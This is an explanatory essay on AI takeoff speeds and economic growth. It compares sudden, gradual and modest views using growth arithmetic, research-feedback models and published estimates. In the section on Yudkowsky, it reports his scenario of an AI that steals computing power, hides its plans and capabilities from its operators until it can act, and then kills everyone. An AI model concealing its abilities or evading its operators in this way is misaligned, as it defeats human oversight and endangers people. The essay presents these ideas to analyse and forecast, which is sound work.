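# AI takeoff speed and GDP growth: sudden explosion, gradual acceleration or a few extra points a year

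## Two kinds of forecast and the arithmetic of growth

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some writers expect it to last days or months and to end in superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Economists who study AI mostly forecast a much less dramatic change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about the future of the US economy. The economy had grown by an average of 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, and the median economist expected growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% by mid-century if AI progress is rapid.

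Some forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, and others are about how much an economy will produce. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating the two as rival answers to one question. Comparing them requires some explanation of the growth figures.

### What a growth rate measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Only final goods are included, to avoid double counting. For example, a loaf of bread counts at its shop price, and the flour in it is not counted again. World output is the sum of every country's GDP.

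Prices rise as well as quantities, so statisticians remove inflation to get real growth. If GDP in current prices rises by 5.5% while prices rise by 3%, real growth is 1.055 / 1.03 − 1, or about 2.4%. When economists say "growth" without qualification, they nearly always mean real growth.

An economy can grow because people work more hours, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because it gets more out of the same hours and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the economists' name for that last source, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They calculate its growth by subtraction:

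TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose output grows by 2.4%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 0.6%, and capital earns a third of national income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for 0.4, which leaves 1 point for TFP. Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) account of the survey gives the same figure for US TFP growth in 2025. The economists surveyed forecast that, under rapid AI progress, it would be 2% for 2030 and 2.5% for 2050.

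TFP is a remainder, so it includes better technology, better management and any errors in the other terms. The split between TFP and capital matters for AI because a boom in data-centre construction can raise GDP growth for some years without raising TFP growth. Building data centres adds to investment, which is part of GDP, and to the stock of capital, while TFP rises when people find better ways to do the same work.

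### Doubling times

Yearly percentages are hard to picture, and the takeoff literature often uses doubling times instead. An economy that grows at a rate *g* multiplies its output by 1 + *g* every year. It has doubled after *T* years, where (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is a decimal, so 2.5% goes in as 0.025.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
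|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4.0 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% takes eight years off the doubling time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a plain-language summary of the survey, puts the US economy in 2050 at $54.7 trillion at the higher rate and $43.7 trillion at the lower, a gap of 25%. Raising growth from 2.4% to 2.5% makes output only about 2.5% larger after 25 years, which would be hard to distinguish from an economy's ordinary ups and downs.

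The lower rows of the table show much faster growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between an economist and a research scientist, Clancy and Besiroglu note that ten years of growth at 20% change output about as much as 90 years at 2%. Growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate, is usually called explosive growth. The table includes four-year and one-year doublings because Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used them to define a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) explains.

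Each row assumes a constant growth rate, which means a constant doubling time and exponential growth. Growth is superexponential when the rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 28 years, the next 14, the next 7, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 56 years. No real economy could double infinitely many times, so any model that predicts this must fail at some point, and what matters is how far it holds before then.

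### What a takeoff measures

The best-known classification of takeoffs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorted them by how long the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three classes:

- a fast takeoff takes minutes to days;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
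- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

Bostrom cared about the classes because they leave people different amounts of time to respond. Governments can try one policy, see it fail and try another if a takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts hours they have only what they prepared beforehand.

In this scheme, a takeoff begins when a machine matches a human in general reasoning and ends when it reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined ability of all humanity. In between, the system matches that combined ability and also passes what he calls the crossover, when its own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. None of these landmarks is defined by economic output, so in principle a system could pass them all inside a single laboratory without its owner selling anything. Bostrom treated the share of the world economy that takes part in a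 takeoff as a separate question, though one related to the takeoff's steepness.

The labels are also confusing. Bostrom's "moderate" covers takeoffs lasting from a few months to several years, and much of today's dispute is about where in that range a takeoff would fall. A takeoff lasting several years could be moderate by his definition and slow by Christiano's. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Its own rough description, AI going from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one, is based on influence, which is different from both capability and output.

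Capability also lacks an agreed unit, though researchers have proxies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difficulty of the tasks AI models complete with an 80% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That is growth of over 200% a year, while US output, growing at 2.4% a year, takes 29 years to double. The comparison is loose. O'Neill and colleagues read the trend as AI becoming more than three times as capable each year, which equates task difficulty with capability, and they add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. Even so, the two rates show that rapid progress in AI and ordinary GDP growth can go together for years.

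The mismatch can also run the other way, with steady technical progress and a sudden jump in output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI part begins at 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2% a year. Total growth is 2.1% in the first year, 3.4% in the fifth and 31% in the tenth. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but it is too small to affect the total much until near the end.

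Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, worries about the opposite case. He argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before GDP accelerates. If either case is possible, growth rates alone don't show how fast the technology is advancing.

### Capability, use and measured output

Arguments about AI and growth tend to mix three separate questions: how fast AI systems become more capable; how fast firms, governments and households put that capability to use; and how much of the result GDP measures.

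Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. They write that AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast its effects on the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may therefore both be right.

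The time between a technology's invention and its effect depends on diffusion, the spread of the technology into actual use. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI could take less time. Sarma and colleagues point out that software reaches users almost at once over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might even speed up its own adoption. But a person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while factories that switched from steam to electric motors had to reorganise their work to get the benefit. User counts are weak evidence of whether that kind of reorganisation has begun with AI.

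The last stage of the RAND scheme covers both the effect and its measurement, so the scheme leaves out a difficulty with GDP. GDP values things at market prices, so a service that becomes nearly free can spread everywhere and still add little to the total. Some survey respondents also doubted that GDP would remain meaningful in a radically changed world. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they pointed out that nobody knows whether economic expansion into outer space would count towards US GDP.

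Different expectations about AI's capabilities explain much of the disagreement between forecasts, but not all of it. O'Neill and colleagues drew five possible paths for world GDP per person up to 2050, ranging from an intelligence explosion (rapid, accelerating gains in capability because AI does the research that improves AI) to human extinction. To plot these on one chart, they had to work out growth rates from what the underlying studies said, partly in numbers and partly in words, which suggests that not all of those studies were forecasting GDP. They attribute the spread largely to a difference in expectations, since AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost any intellectual task a human can) and most economists do not. The low estimates also consider only recent models, such as GPT-4.

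That is a fair criticism of the published low estimates, but it does not explain the survey. Before asking about growth, Karger and colleagues gave respondents a fixed scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. They told respondents that the scenario described capabilities, not adoption. The economists' median growth forecast was no higher than 3.5%, even for the late 2040s. In the researchers' analysis, disagreement about the economic effects of highly capable AI accounted for more of the variation in the experts' long-run forecasts than disagreement about how soon such AI would arrive.

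A large part of the dispute is therefore about how AI will be used and how much it will raise output, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the technology. The survey can only partly settle this, because its scenario describes AI in 2030 and stops well short of Bostrom's strong superintelligence. Respondents had to imagine the following twenty years for themselves, and an economist who answered 3.5% may have been picturing AI that stayed at roughly the level of the scenario.

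### The three positions

On the sudden view, AI that can do AI research improves its successors so quickly that AI goes from human level to superintelligence in days or months, possibly before any change appears in the growth figures. On the gradual view, AI's capabilities and use accelerate together over several years, and economic growth rises visibly until it is explosive. On the modest view, AI spreads much as earlier technologies did and adds between a few tenths of a point and a few points to yearly growth.

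"Fable" is a critic's word for the sudden view, and people who hold that view would not accept it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the idea that AI research could go from clearly sub-human to obviously superhuman results in days or hours "simply absurd", because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such short timescales. This is a strong objection to a takeoff in hours or days, but it mostly does not apply to one that takes many months. People who hold the sudden view disagree about whether they mean days or months. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, which covers anything from minutes to years, and did not rule out a slow one.

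## The case for a sudden intelligence explosion

The case for a sudden explosion began with I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people should want this, and opened the paper by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early.

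Good's argument gives a reason to think the process can repeat, but no reason to think it will keep up its speed. Suppose the first machine adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence, its successor adds 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion depends on how large the later gains are and how long each takes.

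### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated this as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gets back when it uses its intelligence to improve AI. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The neutron count levels off if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

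Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each generation takes as well as on *k*. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to explain the idea and does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

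Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI, depending on *k*. If returns are low, progress fizzles out, because each further step in performance takes exponentially more work and a million artificial geniuses achieve little more than one. If *k* is just above 1, AI adds to an economy that already compounds, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If *k* is well above 1 and generations are short, an AI improves its own software, rents or steals more computers and improves itself again, until it can design molecular machinery and build whatever hardware it needs.

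Yudkowsky thinks returns are probably high, mainly on the evidence of human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become steeply harder to improve. Humans then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use what it learns to improve its own design. This evidence is indirect, and Yudkowsky accepts that the evolutionary record is hard to quantify and that improving AI almost certainly gets harder at a different rate from improving brains.

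He expects an AI to concentrate on software, because new chip factories take years to build. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour beats one that returns a hundredfold in a year, since the hourly gains compound to about 6,300-fold over the year. But he leaves open how long the process would take, saying the period before superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI solves protein structure prediction during its intelligence explosion, as a step towards building molecular machinery. But by 2021 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, could predict structures well enough to start replacing other methods, and no explosion was under way.

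### Why growth would stay on trend

Yudkowsky expects very little of this to show up in economic figures beforehand. Commenting on an essay by Christiano, who expects AI to speed up growth visibly for years before superintelligence, he said he mainly expects growth to continue at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In this scenario, growth never reaches 3,000% a year because the superintelligence kills everyone before the economy has time to respond.

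Regulation is part of Yudkowsky's explanation. He says designing a vaccine already takes about a day and bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. AI could also learn to build houses or translate perfectly and still face planning rules and trade barriers. A superintelligence that acted without permission would avoid these delays. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the debate, reports that he seriously suggests AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

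Yudkowsky also denies that an AI with 95% of the technology of a world-changing system would have even 10% of its impact. He points out that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. An AI's strategy can also make its impact sudden, even if its abilities improve smoothly. An AI that can hide only 95% of its plans from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting. While waiting, it might also conceal how capable it is, so its abilities would not show up in GDP growth figures.

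Yudkowsky's favourite example is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large, but he thinks the important differences are in how they work, and that a fairly small number of genetic changes produced them. The effect was disproportionately large. Humans have far more than ten times as much impact on the planet as chimpanzees, and chimpanzees can't build spacecraft at all.

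Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies work directly on making AI useful, so they should find the useful changes early and in small steps. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution still proves that a small change in design can unlock a very wide range of abilities. Christiano persuaded Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, not to put much weight on the analogy. That seems right, because one species is a small sample and mostly shows that such jumps are possible.

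These arguments also support different conclusions. The chimpanzee example is a reason to expect a jump in capability, while regulation is a reason to expect GDP to lag behind capability, even if AI improved smoothly over ten years. Flat GDP growth before superintelligence would therefore be poor evidence that the takeoff was sudden. Yudkowsky also concedes that AI companies may make money in lightly regulated niches, so GDP stays on trend only if those niches remain small relative to the rest of the economy.

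### The software feedback loop

Yudkowsky's *k* was a metaphor. More recent work uses a standard economic model of research, whose terms researchers can estimate from data. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it does on a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be the amount of research going into it. The model is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

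The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research effort helps, and is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

While people do the research, *R* depends on how many researchers companies hire. If *R* stays constant, growth slows as *A* rises, because the easy ideas run out. Steady growth requires enough new researchers to make up for this:

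*λ* × growth of *R* = *β* × growth of *A*

Dividing the growth rate of *A* by the growth rate of *R* gives *λ*/*β*, the returns parameter *r*. *r* is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives, with a new constant *C*,

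growth rate of *A* = *C* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth now speeds up as software improves if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning *r* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if *r* is below 1, growth gradually slows.

The difference *λ* − *β* also determines how quickly the process accelerates. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*), and the next doubling is shorter by the same factor. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

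- If *λ* − *β* = 0.25, each doubling takes 84% of the time of the last. The doublings take 6 months, then 5.0, 4.2, 3.6 and so on, and the whole infinite series takes 0.5 / (1 − 0.84), or about three years.
- If *λ* − *β* = 1, each doubling takes half the time of the last. The doublings take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and the whole series takes one year.

The one-year case is extreme because, with *λ* at most 1, it requires *β* to be zero, which means that ideas never get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the chips they run on. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one and the next half a year, and speed would become infinite after four years. But chip progress has needed more and more researchers, which rules out a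 *β* of zero.

Neither series describes an overnight takeoff from human-level AI. In the three-year case, software is 10,000 times better after 2.8 years, and a doubling still takes 18 days. Doublings take about a day only once software is a billion times better than at the start. In the one-year case, they take less than a day once software is 256 times better, almost a year after the start. The equation allows enormous changes within a day, but only after a long acceleration that people inside the company could have watched. An overnight takeoff would require the first doubling to take only hours, or a jump that the equation leaves out, such as the one Yudkowsky sees between chimpanzees and humans.

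### What ends the series

Several limits would end the series. One is the time an AI needs to produce its successor, which Ord calls the generation time. In the equation, improvement is continuous, so each gain immediately helps with the next. In practice, an AI has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the change helps. Redesigning the program around a model can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades.

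Ord proves that *A* can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules this out. He argues that the loops that take seconds do not avoid this limit, because they cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of improvements unless the model itself changed.

Growth can accelerate even if each generation of AI models takes some minimum time to produce, because each generation can improve on the last by more than the one before it did. Progress then comes in steps. If a new model took three months to train and each step was larger than the last, an outsider with access only to finished models could still see a very sudden change.

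Ord lists other limits on the level of *A*: the best possible algorithm for a given kind of chip, the best possible chip, the available training data and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. Any of these could stop an explosion far short of the limits of intelligence itself. He thinks it plausible that progress will start at today's exponential rate, speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate and then level off.

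Growth in the human population followed a similar course. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) note in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million in the year 0. Later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Larger populations produced more ideas about farming, which fed still larger populations. Population growth has since slowed.

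### Forecasts and estimates

The best-known modern forecast of a sudden takeoff is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. They considered it plausible that AI would go from superhuman coding to general superintelligence in about a year. For each stage, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* combines estimates of how long human researchers would need without AI's help and how many times faster AI makes the work.

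For example, in the forecast, humans alone would need an estimated 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than the best human. If AI made progress 25 times as fast throughout, this would take nine months. But the speed-up rises towards 250 along the way, so the central dates for the two milestones, July and November 2027, are only four months apart. The estimates of human-only time are extremely uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for this stage and 2.4 to a million years for the final stage, to superintelligence.

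AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because the group now expects less of a speed-up before that point. This change mainly affects when a takeoff could start.

Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought cite an estimate of 1.2 for *r* in software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating, if nobody deliberately slowed it. For two slower loops, they put the chance at about 65% if AI also designs better chips and about 80% if AI and robots also build more of them. A takeoff through chip factories would be easier to see in GDP, because building factories counts as investment. The sudden view depends on the software loop because it needs no new factories. *Preparing for the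 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, suggests that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts growth in AI's efficiency at 0.92 a year and growth in research staff at 0.86, both as continuous rates, which gives a ratio of 1.07. He also collects earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the equation above to each estimate, again with a first doubling of six months, and with *λ* = 1, the most favourable value for an explosion.

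| Evidence | *r* (range) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 115% | No end |
| Mainly the cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 96% | 11 years |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 89% | 4.6 years |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 87% | 3.8 years |
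| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 72% | 1.8 years |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Small differences in these estimates matter a lot, since the central ones alone give anything from a two-year explosion to a gradual slowdown. A lower *λ* would also make each acceleration gentler. At 0.5, the language-model series would take 3.3 years instead of 1.8.

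*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* was written by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They expect so large an effect partly because, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands.

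### Experiments and other obstacles

Those millions of AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The derivation above leaves out this constraint because it assumes that doubling research labour doubles the amount of research.

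Suppose labour and experiments contribute equally, so that *R* depends on the square root of each, and the computing power for experiments is fixed. Doubling *A* then raises *R* by only 41%. The exponent falls from *λ* − *β* to *λ*/2 − *β*, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2, which is higher than any central estimate in the table. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, even a higher *r* would not keep progress accelerating for long. Forethought's figures show a similar effect. Tadepalli lists a range of 1 to 4 for *r* from Daniel Eth and Davidson, while Davidson and colleagues report their range as 0.5 to 2 after allowing for limits on experiments.

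People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers need less computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes this argument to the scenario and notes that about half of the scaling of AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. But those algorithms improved while computing power was growing rapidly, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many of the gains appear mainly in very large models. If so, better algorithms may be of limited use until companies have more chips. However, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. They consider the evidence mixed, and say that software alone probably can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

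Training runs take time as well as chips, currently three months or more. AI could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model that has already been trained, or by finding ways to train models faster, but nobody knows how much either approach can help.

Another objection is that AI may stay bad at some parts of research. Running more copies of a mediocre researcher does not replace a brilliant one, and the tasks AI cannot do would hold back the rest. Tadepalli models this by separating efficiency (how much AI does per unit of computing) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Both have to improve quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating. But AI never has to do every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast.

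Tadepalli finds that capability has probably been improving fast enough, with a returns figure of 3.45, while efficiency, at 1.07, is close to the threshold. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it does not address the objection about experiments.

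Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration before full automation. They estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best generally available models gained 16 points. Even if AI made the company's research four times as productive over that period, an estimate based on a staff survey, each point raised productivity by only about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is probably too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing, so it could still reach the threshold soon.

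If an acceleration did begin, it might also be narrow. Coding and improving algorithms give quick, clear feedback, so AI can practise on them with little human help. In biology and much other practical work, feedback is slower and data are harder to get. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could therefore become rapidly better at AI research without becoming much better at most paid work. GDP could then stay on trend during an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky predicts, but without the deaths he also predicts. Whether that lasted would depend on how soon the gains spread to the rest of the economy.

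## The case for a gradual takeoff with explosive growth

People who expect a gradual takeoff think the gains from AI would spread through the economy early, because AI well short of superintelligence would already be doing much of the world's work. If the gains stayed inside AI companies, GDP could remain on trend for a while despite rapid progress in AI research. Supporters of the gradual view agree that growth could eventually become explosive, and they disagree with the sudden view mostly about the years before that. They expect visible intermediate stages because of how they think technologies develop, and they rely on standard growth theory to argue that growth of 20 to 30% a year is possible.

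### What "slow" means

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He uses output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones, though critics dispute that it is.

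An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu note in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that China sustained growth of about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15% at its fastest. In a slow takeoff, the whole world economy would grow faster than that for four years.

Growth can also accelerate sharply and still fit the definition of a slow takeoff. If doubling times shrink by a steady ratio, the takeoff is slow as long as each doubling takes at least about a quarter as long as the one before. Doublings of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years fit easily, but a jump from a 28-year doubling to a six-month one does not. AI Impacts checked economic history for doublings that broke this pattern and identified the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming, as a likely exception.

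Robin Hanson defended a version of the gradual view against Yudkowsky in 2008, before Christiano's essay, and Astral Codex Ten describes Christiano as having taken over from him. Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be uploads, which are detailed computer copies of human brains. That now looks unlikely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading.

Hanson's economic argument does not depend on uploads. In a growth model he published in 2001, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, machines are expensive at first and do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. As computers get cheaper, machines take over most other jobs. Economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40% a year. At that rate, output doubles about every two years.

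### Why weaker AI would come first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. He argues that this weaker AI would already transform the economy. It might not be enough for growth of 100% a year, but it could be enough for 50%. He thinks the gap between the two stages is likely to be years rather than months or decades.

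Investment incentives are a large part of the argument. Christiano argues that if a company could raise a huge sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker AI that could transform the economy. Its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. If investors pay for every useful step, no single project should find a large gain that everyone else has missed.

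He makes similar arguments about self-improvement and adoption. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it, and should already speed up research. Companies adopt today's AI slowly and would adopt very powerful AI quickly, so he expects a period in between when they adopt it at a moderate speed.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first, but denies that they come early enough or matter enough to change the economy. He replied that mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by only a month, or possibly an hour. Christiano's observation about slightly worse versions can't settle this, because it gives the order of events but not the time between them. The argument from profits is stronger, since investors have a reason to look for useful weaker systems as early as possible, but it assumes that such systems can earn large profits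 before the stronger ones arrive.

Christiano's argument depends partly on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the gap between AI that can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than a year, 50% that it will be less than four years and 75% that it will be less than ten. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread, so in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI arrives while earlier AI is still spreading. This weakens Christiano's argument but doesn't defeat it, because AI that could do 90% of knowledge work might greatly increase output even if only some firms used it.

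Tom Davidson has modelled how long the intermediate stages might last. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his work, he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do 100%. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. But for cognitive work, he gave about a 25% chance that the step from 20% to 100% takes less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. Progress in his model is continuous, but a government that needed five years to pass and enforce a law would probably be too late.

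### How narrow the boundary is

Christiano has become less confident that takeoff will be slow by his own definition. He used to put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%. In a later comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised it to 40–50%, though nearly all of that was for takeoffs close to the boundary between slow and fast. He put the probability of much more abrupt takeoffs below 10%.

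The comment explains where the boundary lies with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the table, human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
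| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in the fifth year. The takeoff is therefore fast if AI output grows by more than roughly a factor of three each year. Even in this borderline case, growth is clearly abnormal by the second year, three years before output doubles in a single year.

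Christiano thought the output of AI was already growing faster than threefold a year, which would make the takeoff fast if the model were complete. But he expected several things to slow the takeoff down. People and AI produce more together than they would separately, so AI adds to output earlier than the model assumes. AI progress also needs new computers and large experiments, which grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. Investment in AI also can't keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

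Takeoff could be faster if most AI systems work on AI research, where very few people work. Progress could then accelerate once AI did as much work as millions of people, long before it did as much as the billions of people in the whole economy. Christiano thinks the biggest uncertainty is how much revenue general AI earns before it transforms the economy. If that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considers a slow takeoff very likely.

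### Growth when machines replace workers

To explain how an entire economy could grow by 20% a year, growth theorists start with the scarcity of workers.

Buying more machines has diminishing returns today because people have to operate them. In a standard model where capital earns a third of national income, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. Output per machine falls, but machines still wear out at the same rate. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless the workforce grows or technology improves.

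Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, so output is proportional to capital:

output = *A* × *K*

*K* is the amount of capital, including the machines that replace workers, and *A* now stands for yearly output per unit of capital rather than for software quality. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and a share *δ* of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by *sAK* − *δK* in a year. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

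growth = *sA* − *δ*

Suppose the economy invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year.

- If three dollars of capital produce one dollar of output a year, *A* is one third and growth is 8.3% − 5%, or 3.3%.
- If one dollar of capital produces one dollar of output a year, *A* is 1 and growth is 25% − 5%, or 20%.

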